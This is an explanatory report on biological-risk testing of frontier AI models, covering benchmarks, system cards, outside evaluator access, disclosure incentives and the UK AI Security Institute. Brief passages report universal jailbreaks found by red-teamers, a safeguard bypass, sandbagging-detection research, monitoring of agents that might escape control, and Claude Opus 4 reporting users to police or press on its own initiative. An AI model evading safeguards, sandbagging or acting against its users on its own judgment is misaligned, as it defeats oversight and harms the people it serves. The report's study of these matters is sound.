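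That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that they could no longer show their models to be safe without extra safeguards, which is a weaker finding than that the models were dangerous. Their evidence was not entirely independent, because the leading developers share the Virology Capabilities Test through the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI's reasoning was also harder for outsiders to follow. Of the company reports that Ho and Berg had reviewed a month earlier, only Anthropic's gave a clear risk threshold for individual tests. Anthropic had also published enough for someone to do the arithmetic and notice the puzzle of the 125%.

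### What the benchmarks measure

Three public benchmarks appeared most often in the reports Ho and Berg reviewed, and they differ a lot in how much they reveal about biological weapons.

Questions in the Virology Capabilities Test often include an image. In the hardest format, a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Ho and Berg consider this test the most informative of the three because its writers aimed to test practical knowledge that people can't look up.

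FutureHouse, a research organisation, created LAB-Bench to find out whether AI could be a useful assistant in biology. Its multiple-choice questions cover skills such as reading figures and working with DNA sequences. For one part, FutureHouse put artificial errors into published laboratory protocols and asked models to find them. Ho and Berg doubt that these resemble the errors people make in practice, and point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

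The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Its creators wanted to help researchers remove hazardous knowledge from models. Ho and Berg say that many of the questions read like a science quiz and have little to do with laboratory work.

When a test measures knowledge that an attacker needs but that isn't enough for an attack, a low score is more informative than a high one. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of models capable of helping a novice would pass, but so would 60% of models that couldn't help. A pass would multiply the odds that a model is dangerous by about 1.6 (95 ÷ 60), while a fail would divide them by eight (40 ÷ 5). This reasoning assumes that the model was trying and that the testers prompted it well.

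By mid-2025, most models were passing the tests. Ho and Berg found that leading models had largely saturated LAB-Bench and WMDP, with scores so high that the tests could barely distinguish between models. In its card, Anthropic also called the Virology Capabilities Test saturated, because an earlier Claude model had already beaten the experts. Ho and Berg thought this was a mistake, since the best score at the time was 43.8%. Both had a point, because the test could no longer rule danger out but could still show whether a new model was better than the last.

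### Eight companies compared

Ho and Berg looked at what eight companies had published about their biology tests by June 2025 and found that the evidence was uneven.

| Company and model | Biology tests | Share that were benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 10 | about 40% |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | 4 | about 50% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | about 80% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Tests reported, with almost no detail | n/a |
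| xAI, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek | None found | n/a |

The percentages are based on very few tests, so one more or one fewer would change them considerably. The missing results further down the table matter more. Officials had no company results to rely on for DeepSeek's models. xAI wrote in a draft policy that it had "examined utilizing" four biology tests, but did not report whether it had used them.

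Reporting improved unevenly. Anthropic's biology section grew from a few paragraphs to more than ten pages in about 15 months, but OpenAI's section for o3 and o4-mini was substantially shorter than those for its previous models. Ho and Berg also found it hard to compare companies except on the saturated benchmarks. For example, nobody outside OpenAI could tell how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's acquisition trial, although the two companies' models were about equally capable.

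Ho and Berg thought the tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but their review did not conclude that the companies were exaggerating. They also thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Opus 4. These views are compatible because weak evidence can justify a precaution if the possible harm is large enough, even though it doesn't establish that the danger exists.

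Peppin and colleagues had assessed the evidence more harshly in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). They argued that a claim about AI and biological risk needs a plausible account of how the harm would happen and a sound way to test that account. They found the existing studies immature, often speculative, and limited in their methods and transparency, and concluded that the models available at the time posed no immediate risk. Several of them worked for Cohere, which sells language models, so they also had an interest in the outcome. Their conclusion about risk applied to models that are now two years old, so it holds up less well than their criticism of the methods.

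Critics of the company tests often add that written answers can't show whether someone could do the laboratory work. Anthropic conceded much of this in the Opus 4 card, writing that it was uncertain how much hands-on skill matters, that some experts considered the barrier overstated, and that it had funded longer studies to find out. This is a reasonable answer, but it means the company had to make its decision before the most relevant evidence existed.

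### The system cards of autumn 2026

The latest reports are longer and focus on a different question. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one model. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted customers. The thresholds are now called CB-1, which covers helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2, which covers novel weapons. A model crosses CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

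Anthropic has more or less stopped trying to settle the question about novices. The company finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1, and it treats its most capable models as if they do. Mythos 5.1 scored 81% and 87% on the long virology tasks, both above the 80% line, and 58% on an updated version of the Virology Capabilities Test. These scores now have little influence on what Anthropic does, because it applies the CB-1 safeguards anyway.

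The decision on CB-2 depends mostly on expert opinion. Red-teamers rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Of the three chemistry experts, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0. A panel this small and divided can't support a precise conclusion.

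In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models. They had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of the other three. The best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the non-specialists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

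That result seems to conflict with the conclusion that Mythos 5.1 can't replace scarce experts. Anthropic responds that the model rarely had original ideas, misjudged what was practical and made errors that only a knowledgeable user would catch. The specialists did notice a technical problem that the model had missed. But no teams worked without AI, so the exercise can't show how much the model contributed to the non-specialists' success.

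The thresholds have also changed. In May 2025, a model reached Anthropic's threshold on the DNA-screening test if it fully succeeded on at least one target against several screening methods. By September 2026, even the "low concern" level required success on all ten targets. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one target. That may not have reached the 2025 threshold, which also depended on the number of screening methods. Anthropic had good reason to distrust the test, because the automatic marking could pass designs that would not work, and it plans to drop the test. But a reader who saw only the 2026 card would not know that the threshold was once much lower. The contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also list an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to company policy.

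*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside critique, agrees that the model probably does not cross the CB-2 threshold, but objects that the judgement may have depended on fewer than ten experts. It also estimates that people in one computational test had two to ten times the model's resources, which could have lowered the model's score. METR had ten working days to test the model's ability to do AI research, but the critique found no comparable outside assessment of its biology capabilities.

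Anthropic released the next version, 5.2, in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a larger planning exercise, in which graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again decided that the model was below CB-2. Mowshowitz, a writer who regularly reviews system cards, agreed, but wanted to know what higher number would have changed the decision. Without a stated number, a model could cross the threshold through a series of small increases, none large enough to force a decision. Anthropic warned of the same "frog-boiling effect" in its 2025 card, when discussing the creative biology questions.

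Anthropic can reply that it doesn't wait for the threshold, since it gave Mythos 5 and 5.1 extra biology safeguards even though it judged both to be below CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* takes this as a sign that the real decisions are made between thresholds, and proposes published warning levels there. These would help officials, who can now see the extra safeguards but not the rule for adding them.

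OpenAI's reports raise some of the same problems. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the company rates its November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as High for biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for tests of the High level, tests of the "Critical" level above it, and "additional informational assessments".

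*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two clever new tests. In one, the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics, so the answers can't have been in its training data. In the other, the model carries out a simulated laboratory project with three harmless organisms. OpenAI is honest in calling these tests exploratory, but that leaves officials unsure how to interpret a high score.

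SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside biology assessment that took 18 days from first access to the final report, which SecureBio delivered four days before the model's release. SecureBio found no distinct step change in biological ability. It also found that an early version, with OpenAI's separate filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading DNA screening. This finding prompted OpenAI to supply a corrected version before release, which refused all of them. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw probably never put the public at risk.

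Comparisons between companies may also be getting easier. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life-sciences model, lists a test of predictions about a harmless virus used in gene therapy, and Anthropic's card includes a test with the same name. If both companies use the same version, officials could compare their models on a newer test than the saturated benchmarks.

### How much do information hazards explain?

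The companies' strongest reply to critics who ask for more detail is that some of it is an information hazard. A full set of weapons questions with a marking scheme, or a list of the steps at which a model is most useful, could help an attacker. Publishing test questions also spoils them for testing later models. Ho and Berg acknowledge these trade-offs.

Many of the details missing from the reports would not help anyone make a weapon. These include the maximum score in the acquisition trial, the definition of "raw uplift", the number of experts on a panel, how hard the testers tried to get the best out of a model, and the score that would have led to a different decision. Ho and Berg concluded that information hazards were unlikely to be the full explanation for the omissions. Commercial secrecy and lack of time are other plausible reasons, and some reports have appeared late or not at all.

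*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the 2025 reporting standard, lets developers be more open about their tests without publishing the questions. It recommends reporting what threat a test relates to, how the developers built and marked it, how they prompted the model, which people they compared the model with, and how the result affected their decision. Anthropic's account of the acquisition trial meets a fair amount of the standard, giving the group sizes, time limit, markers and thresholds, but not the range of marks. A company could follow the standard perfectly and still describe a poor test, because good reporting reveals a test's weaknesses but doesn't fix them.

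Outside reviews of system cards have the same limit. The Norwegian research institute Simula compared the transparency and verifiability of cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that the aim was not to evaluate the models themselves.

When publishing results really would be dangerous, a company has good reason to keep them from the public, but not from every qualified person outside the company. It can let a trusted outsider read everything, ask questions and publish a conclusion without the details. The critique of the Mythos 5.1 card recommends this for every major release and notes that SecureBio has done something similar with one of Anthropic's risk reports.

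## What can officials not see?

An official who reads a system card sees only the tests the company chose to describe. The company also has the model, the full results, the details of its safeguards and sometimes better models it hasn't released. Some outsiders have seen parts of this, mostly under voluntary agreements whose terms vary between companies and between reviews of the same company.

### The model and the time to test it

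Outsiders without access to a model before its release must test the public product. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* explains that this is a poor substitute because the product's safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, and limits on the number of requests may prevent testers from running a test often enough to get a reliable score. By the time they find a dangerous capability, the public already has access to it.

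OpenAI and Anthropic have routinely given CAISI and UK AISI early access to their main models under voluntary agreements. Other companies have been less clear about what they share. The model cards for Google's Gemini 2.5 and xAI's Grok 4 don't explicitly mention sharing information with the government, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The companies may still have shared information, since xAI had signed an agreement with the Biden administration and Google lists work with governments among its AI principles. But the cards don't show whether any official had tested the models.

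"Access" can also mean very different things. With black-box access, a tester can send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gave to each word, and may let the tester retrain the model on new data. With white-box access, the tester can examine and alter the model's internal calculations. *Expanding External Access* defines three levels of access by combining these types with the information and time testers get. The levels are an interpretation of the EU's code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

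| Level | Access to the model | Main information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box, including versions without refusals or filters | Topics in the training data, how the safeguards perform, and the company's assurances about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| 2 | Grey-box | Also a detailed description of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days |
| 3 | White-box | Also full test reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

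The unrestricted version belongs to the lowest level because much else depends on it. Some outsiders, including Active Site and SecureBio, have had access to versions with fewer safeguards. Developers have good reason to be careful about who gets one, since a dishonest tester could use it to do harm.

Developers have at times offered parts of level 2. For example, OpenAI has let outsiders retrain some models and see word probabilities. As of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried white-box access on any model whose weights the developer keeps private. On openly available models, white-box methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that ordinary questioning missed, so testers who can only ask questions may underestimate a model's risks. White-box access also carries the greatest risk of theft, because a tester might reconstruct parts of the model.

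Outside evaluators have also had little time to test models. They had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, well short of the EU code's 20 business days. UK AISI was among those that tested Sonnet 4.5. A week is enough to run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but it is usually too short to write new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or repeat a test that went wrong.

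A longer testing period has a drawback besides delay. Developers keep changing a model until shortly before release, so a tester who starts a month early may report on a version the public never gets.

### Results, safeguards and internal models

A system card gives scores, but an outsider who wants to check them needs the transcripts and the marking scheme. These would show whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability, refused to answer or was prompted carelessly, and whether the markers were too generous. Companies have sometimes shared much less. When METR evaluated an OpenAI model in 2025, OpenAI confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict its own. This was useful, but METR had to trust OpenAI's reading of results METR had not seen.

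Unpublished material can change an outside reviewer's conclusions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used Anthropic's internal report to assess a risk other than biosecurity, that its models might cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

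The UK and US governments have seen a good deal of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards. The companies gave UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their classifiers, the programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous content. They also shared the classifiers' scores, known weaknesses and details of how the safeguards fit together. Both companies said that working with the agencies helped them find flaws in their defences. Almost everyone else has to rely on published descriptions of the safeguards.

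Those descriptions can be wrong without anyone intending to mislead. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. The discovery led Anthropic to raise its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". Officials who had relied on the earlier rating could hardly have found the gap, since Anthropic itself had missed it.

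Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest for officials to follow, because they may never have a system card. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was an internal one, which the company called "Model 2" in its August Risk Report and judged slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Officials learned of it a month later, from a report that Anthropic chose to publish.

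Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an outside evaluator, study AI agents working inside their own operations in a pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The study dealt with agents that might escape control, so it can't fill the gap in what officials know about biological risks. It does show that competing companies will sometimes open their internal work to the same evaluator.

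### The right to publish

An evaluator who has seen everything is of limited use to officials if the company decides what the evaluator can tell them. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the company's review. But a company with a veto could still block a later report.

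Anthropic has since given up the veto in its main arrangement with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access much like an employee's. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, for security and commercial reasons. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

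The journalist Syzov (2026) reports in *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* that Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may tell the public about the redactions and whether it thinks they were justified, but may not reveal what they cover.

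Those categories can still cover a lot. In November, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. That is more than a system card usually tells them, but they still can't check whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

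Parliament could not see the full report either. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". In the same letter she praised the company's work with UK AISI. A government institute may therefore have close access to a company while the legislators who would write the law see only the redacted version.

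The redactions were meant to keep commercial secrets from other AI developers. A report on biology would give a company another reason to remove material, often a better one and harder for outsiders to dispute.

### Why companies hold back

Companies publish little, but some publish more than others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A young industry would be expected to score badly by those standards, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. The scores measure written commitments, so a company with a vague policy may behave better than its score suggests. Officials would have trouble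 checking this, because phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

Even a clear promise doesn't guarantee timely information. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google agreed to report publicly on what its systems could do and on how outsiders, including governments, had helped assess the risks. Egan and colleagues report that when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro the following year, a brief model card appeared three weeks after the launch, and a fuller safety evaluation took more than a month. People had already been using the model for weeks when the evaluation came out. Sixty UK parliamentarians from several parties criticised the delay.

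Companies hold back partly for commercial reasons. An evaluator who works for several developers might carry one company's methods to another, even unintentionally. Supervising testers also takes staff time just before a launch, when a company has least to spare. *Expanding External Access* argues that companies could handle most of these problems with confidentiality agreements, testing on their own premises and temporary accounts, as other industries do. On that view, level 2 is already "clearly within reach".

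Legal advice can also limit what officials see. Egan and colleagues mention a report that one frontier developer was advised not to work with the government on assessments of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, because cooperation might expose the company to liability or regulation. They do not name the developer, and one second-hand case is weak evidence of how common such advice is. The concern is understandable, though, because a company that helps officials document a danger also creates a record that someone could later use against it.

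*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes a more specific problem created by US export law. The Commerce Department controls information that has both civilian and military uses, and the State Department controls information about military items, including some biological agents. The rules generally exempt published science but not confidential test results, and a model may combine public facts into new information that the rules cover.

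Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled information to a foreign national in the US counts as exporting it to that person's country. An American tester who sends controlled results to a British colleague in California has therefore exported them to the UK. Getting permission can take a month or more, while companies try to finish their tests in weeks. Companies can delay the model's release, leave foreign experts out of the testing, or risk civil and criminal penalties.

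The Commerce Department's rules waive the licence for some biological information shared with nationals of 43 countries, including most Western allies. The State Department's rules have no such waiver for biological agents. Either department can grant permission for several years at a time, so a company that plans ahead can avoid some of the delay. Another Commerce rule forbids Americans to assist in the design of biological weapons anywhere in the world. Bloomfield and colleagues think a good-faith tester who gets dangerous answers out of a model should not fall under it, but wanted the department to say so.

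OpenAI asked the White House in October 2025 for a general authorisation to run these tests without individual licences. The company had an interest in lighter rules, but the three lawyers identified a similar problem. They also point out that the same law gives companies a reason to test, because it could also be an illegal export if a released model gave controlled information to foreign users.

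The problem remained in July 2026, when Hersman (2026) wrote in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that a company could face penalties for sharing controlled findings, so keeping quiet was safer. Hersman is a former head of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction. Export law could plausibly explain why a company wouldn't send transcripts to a foreign tester, but not why a model card would be three weeks late.

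Companies can also suffer for being frank. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4, when encouraged to take the initiative, would often try to report serious wrongdoing by its users to the police or the press. The company drew criticism for this, but others then tested rival models and found that several sometimes did the same. Egan and colleagues observe that a developer that looks for problems and reports them can seem to have a riskier model than a competitor that says nothing.

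### When silence gives a company away

Economists have argued that staying silent should not work. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that when sellers know how good their products are and can prove it, sceptical buyers can force nearly all of the sellers to disclose what they know.

Suppose three developers have tested their models and got risk scores of 10, 50 and 90 on an invented scale. Officials know that all three have tested and what the three scores are, but not which score belongs to which developer. Each developer wants to look safe. It can publish its true score or say nothing, but it can't publish a false one.

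If all three developers say nothing, officials can only assume the average score, 50, for each. The low-risk developer does better by publishing its 10. The two silent developers then average 70, so the middle one does better by publishing its 50. Officials then know that the last developer's score is 90, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

The argument fails if a silent developer might never have run the test, a possibility that the economist Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose there are six developers, two each with true risks of 10, 50 and 90, and only one from each pair has tested. The tested developers at 10 and 50 publish their scores. The tested developer at 90 stays silent, as do the three that have nothing to publish. Officials can't tell these four apart, so they judge each by the group's average risk of 60, and the developer that scored 90 looks 30 points safer than it is.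 The tested developer at 50 can't gain by staying silent too, because it would then be judged by an average of 58.

Developers can hide bad results more easily when fewer of them test. With the same mix of risks, if 90% of developers had tested, officials should infer a risk of 80 from a developer's silence. If only 10% had, they should infer a risk of about 51, barely higher than they would assume with no information. A developer that expects a bad result may also decide not to test at all.

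Officials' position with AI has been closer to the second version. xAI, for example, described its biology tests so vaguely that readers could not tell whether it had bad results, good results or none. Even if information hazards kept the scores secret, officials would learn something from a list of the tests each company had run, because a company that had tested could no longer appear not to have done so.

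The theory also depends on publishing having no drawbacks and on the audience thinking the worst of any company that stays silent. But publishing can expose a company to export penalties and reveal commercial secrets. And in the case of Claude Opus 4, critics targeted the company that had disclosed information.

### What governments know that companies do not

Intelligence agencies may have secret information about which groups or states want biological weapons, how they are trying to get them and where they are stuck. A company needs this information to judge whether its tests resemble a real attack. Without it, the company has to guess what the attacker in its tests would already know, and both its thresholds and its classifiers depend on that guess.

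Governments have difficulty sharing classified findings with AI companies. Company staff need security clearances, which are slow to obtain, and Hersman expects clearances to remain limited to a small number of US citizens. Many of the people who build and test the models are foreign nationals. Governments can prepare less secret versions of their findings, but these may leave out the details testers would most want.

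Companies and government agencies have established ways to exchange warnings about cybersecurity, at least on unclassified matters. Hersman found no equivalent for biological risks from AI. She proposes a permanent centre where company and government staff with security clearances could compare intelligence with what companies see their users doing. The government could also run classified tests on new models there.

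Companies would need some assurance before they joined. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after someone found what the company considered a narrow way past their safeguards. Anthropic restored access 18 days later. The dispute was mainly about hacking, but a company could reasonably expect similar treatment if it reported a biological finding. Hersman therefore wants rules to stop officials from using what companies share to punish them. Such rules would probably make companies more open, but could also make it harder for a regulator to act on what it learned.

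Most governments are worse off than the American and British ones because they have little access to frontier models before release and know much less about the threat. According to Hersman, this gap in knowledge existed before AI, and most governments' limited access to the models will widen it.

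## How did the United Kingdom build its own testing capacity?

The British government decided in 2023 that it needed its own testers. On 26 October that year, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, pointed out in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that only the organisations developing AI were testing its safety. He concluded that the country "should not rely on them marking their own homework" (Sunak, 2023).

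Sunak argued that developers did not always understand what their models might become capable of, and that they were competing to build the best models quickest. He also thought that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. This matters especially in biology, because intelligence agencies may know things about possible attackers that companies don't. The first danger he listed was that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons.

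Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute rather than a law. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, and the institute would build that understanding inside government first. This order was defensible, but it meant the new testers would need the companies' permission to see the models. Sunak presented this as a strength, because the companies had already trusted the UK with "privileged access".

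The companies were involved from the beginning. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting at Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. This shows how small the circle of people involved was, but because he had already left office, it is not evidence that the institute favoured the company.

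### The Bletchley agreement

A week after the speech, Sunak hosted the summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out what participants in the summit's closing session agreed. Ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI took part in the session. China, which Sunak had invited to the summit, did not.

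The participants agreed that models needed rigorous testing for dangerous capabilities before and after release. Governments planned to invest in their own testers and to share results with other countries where safe. But the text consisted of plans and a "shared ambition". No company promised to hand over a particular model, and the agreement set no minimum time for testing and no penalty for refusing.

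One passage gave governments an increasing role in the outside testing of models "developed within their countries", without changing the responsibilities of governments in countries where people used the models. Because American companies build most of the leading models, the first part of the passage favours the US government, while the second favours all other governments, including the UK's. Nobody had to choose between the two parts in 2023, but the passage became important three years later.

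### Money and staff

The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that had been hiring for about four months. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* says that the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, stayed on to chair the institute. Sunak had put £100 million into the taskforce as a starting sum rather than an annual budget. He said this was more than any other country had spent on AI safety, and he promised to keep funding the work for the rest of the decade. The institute also got priority access to new national supercomputers. Three years later, Bloomberg still described it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

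Hiring was probably harder than finding the money, because few people outside the companies had ever worked on a frontier model. By February 2024, the AI Security Institute had recruited leaders from DeepMind and the University of Oxford and hired 23 researchers, according to progress reports on its blog. By May it had more than 30 technical staff and plans for an office in San Francisco, close to the companies. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had come from OpenAI and later also advised the prime minister on AI.

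Former company staff know where a test is likely to go wrong and what to ask a developer for. They may also have friends at the companies they test, or hope to work there again. The institute could hardly have avoided these conflicts of interest in 2023, since the alternative was to hire people with no inside experience of frontier models. Later directors came from government. Adam Beaumont, who led the institute in late 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

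### How the institute tests biology

The institute's basic method is to test models on a private set of biology and chemistry questions written by specialists. People with doctorates or similar experience answer the same questions, and the institute compares their scores with the model's. A model's score means little without this expert baseline, because whether 60% is a strong score depends on whether experts average 40% or 80%.

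In May 2024 the institute published its first technical results from testing AI models, covering biology, chemistry, hacking, the ability to act independently and the strength of safeguards. It had asked the models more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions. It did not name the models, so readers could not use the results to check a particular system card.

The institute has the same good reasons as the companies to keep its questions private, but that prevents outsiders from judging how good the questions are. Officials who rely on the institute have to trust its question writers, much as they had to trust the companies' writers. The institute has less reason to want reassuring results, though, since it has no product to sell.

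Written questions reveal little about practical work, as critics of the companies' tests also point out. In 2024 the institute published a method for testing models on longer scientific tasks, which require the kind of extended help a researcher might want. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 also drew on laboratory work by people without expertise, and concluded that models were helping them do things they could not have done before. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) notes the institute's caution that results from controlled tests may not carry over to the real world.

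The institute has put considerable effort into the quality of its tests. Some of this work deals with "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in a test than it could. In a 2025 exercise, researchers compared ten ways of detecting it. A 2026 study examined the limits that testers usually place on how much computing power a model can use during a task. Raising those limits changed how capable the models appeared and how fast they seemed to be improving. A government that spends little on computing power for its tests may therefore get a falsely reassuring result.

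Other parts of government use this expertise. In October 2026 Ken McCallum, head of the domestic intelligence service MI5, described the service's new centre for assessing threats from AI, which draws on the institute and other agencies. This collaboration partly makes up for a weakness in the companies' tests, whose designers must guess what a real attacker would already know.

### Getting access in 2024

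The institute said in February 2024 that it had begun pre-deployment testing. That month, the Financial Times reported that companies wanted to know more about the tests, including how long they would take and how the institute would give feedback. In April, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer that had given the institute anything like early access. OpenAI and Meta had not, and Anthropic was still working out how to provide it.

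The companies' questions were fair. A developer that hands over an unreleased model risks a leak or a delayed launch, and in early 2024 the institute had almost no track record by which companies could judge those risks. But Sunak had said the UK already had privileged access, and six months after Bletchley it still lacked most of that access.

An agreement with the United States helped. On 2 April 2024 the two governments' institutes agreed to test models jointly, share access and research, and exchange staff. They published the results of two joint pre-deployment tests that year.

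| Model | Developer | Public release | Joint results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 |

Both tests covered biology, hacking and software development, and the first also covered safeguards. The institutes compared each model with earlier ones and published the scores, so outsiders could now read a government's findings about a named model. The institutes said their testing time was limited but did not say how many days they had. They published the results four weeks after Claude's release and 13 days after o1's. Pre-deployment testing can help a developer fix a problem before release, but in these cases it gave legislators and outside scientists no warning before the models came out.

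### More models and a narrower remit

In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) described this as a move to "a clearer, more focused remit". By the end of that year the institute had tested more than 30 models, and access had become routine. The government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all included commitments to work with the institute, and Google DeepMind had signed a separate research partnership.

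Much of the institute's biology work with OpenAI and Anthropic that year was about safeguards. Its red-teamers tried to get dangerous biological help out of the companies' systems and found dozens of weaknesses, including new "universal jailbreaks", methods that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of questions. These tests show how easily someone could get around the safeguards, but they don't measure how much uplift the model would give without them.

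Beaumont thinks developers keep working with the institute because its tests are rigorous and reproducible. Developers also benefit because a skilled team finds holes in their defences before an attacker does. If that is right, cooperation should be easiest when the institute's findings help a company fix its product and hardest when they might stop a launch. No public case has yet tested the harder situation.

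The institute continued to have access to the most capable models in 2026. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that it was one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

In October 2026 the institute published two studies of specialised biological tools, which are AI models trained on data such as protein sequences instead of ordinary text. One examined "open-weight" protein models, which anyone can download and modify. Their developers can leave dangerous data out of training, hoping the model never learns from it. The institute found that this worked and did little damage to the model's other abilities, but that someone might undo it by training the model further.

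The other study tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild a published biological tool from limited information. Some developers give only approved users access to such tools. That restriction protects much less if an agent can rebuild the tool from a scientific paper.

Neither study needed an unreleased model from a frontier developer, so the institute could choose its own questions and timetable. The studies are therefore some of its most independent biology work. They are also useful to officials in a different way from a system card, because they examine whether a type of safeguard works at all rather than whether one company's product is safe.

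### The AI Biosecurity Lab

Two days before the institute published those studies, the government announced a second organisation. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent non-profit with up to £300 million in funding.

| Source | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million | Government funding |
| OpenAI | £100 million | Computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models |
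| Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Model credits, model access and technical support |

The two companies could therefore supply two-thirds of the total. Google DeepMind will also collaborate on research, and Basecamp Research, a British company, will provide its biological models and expertise.

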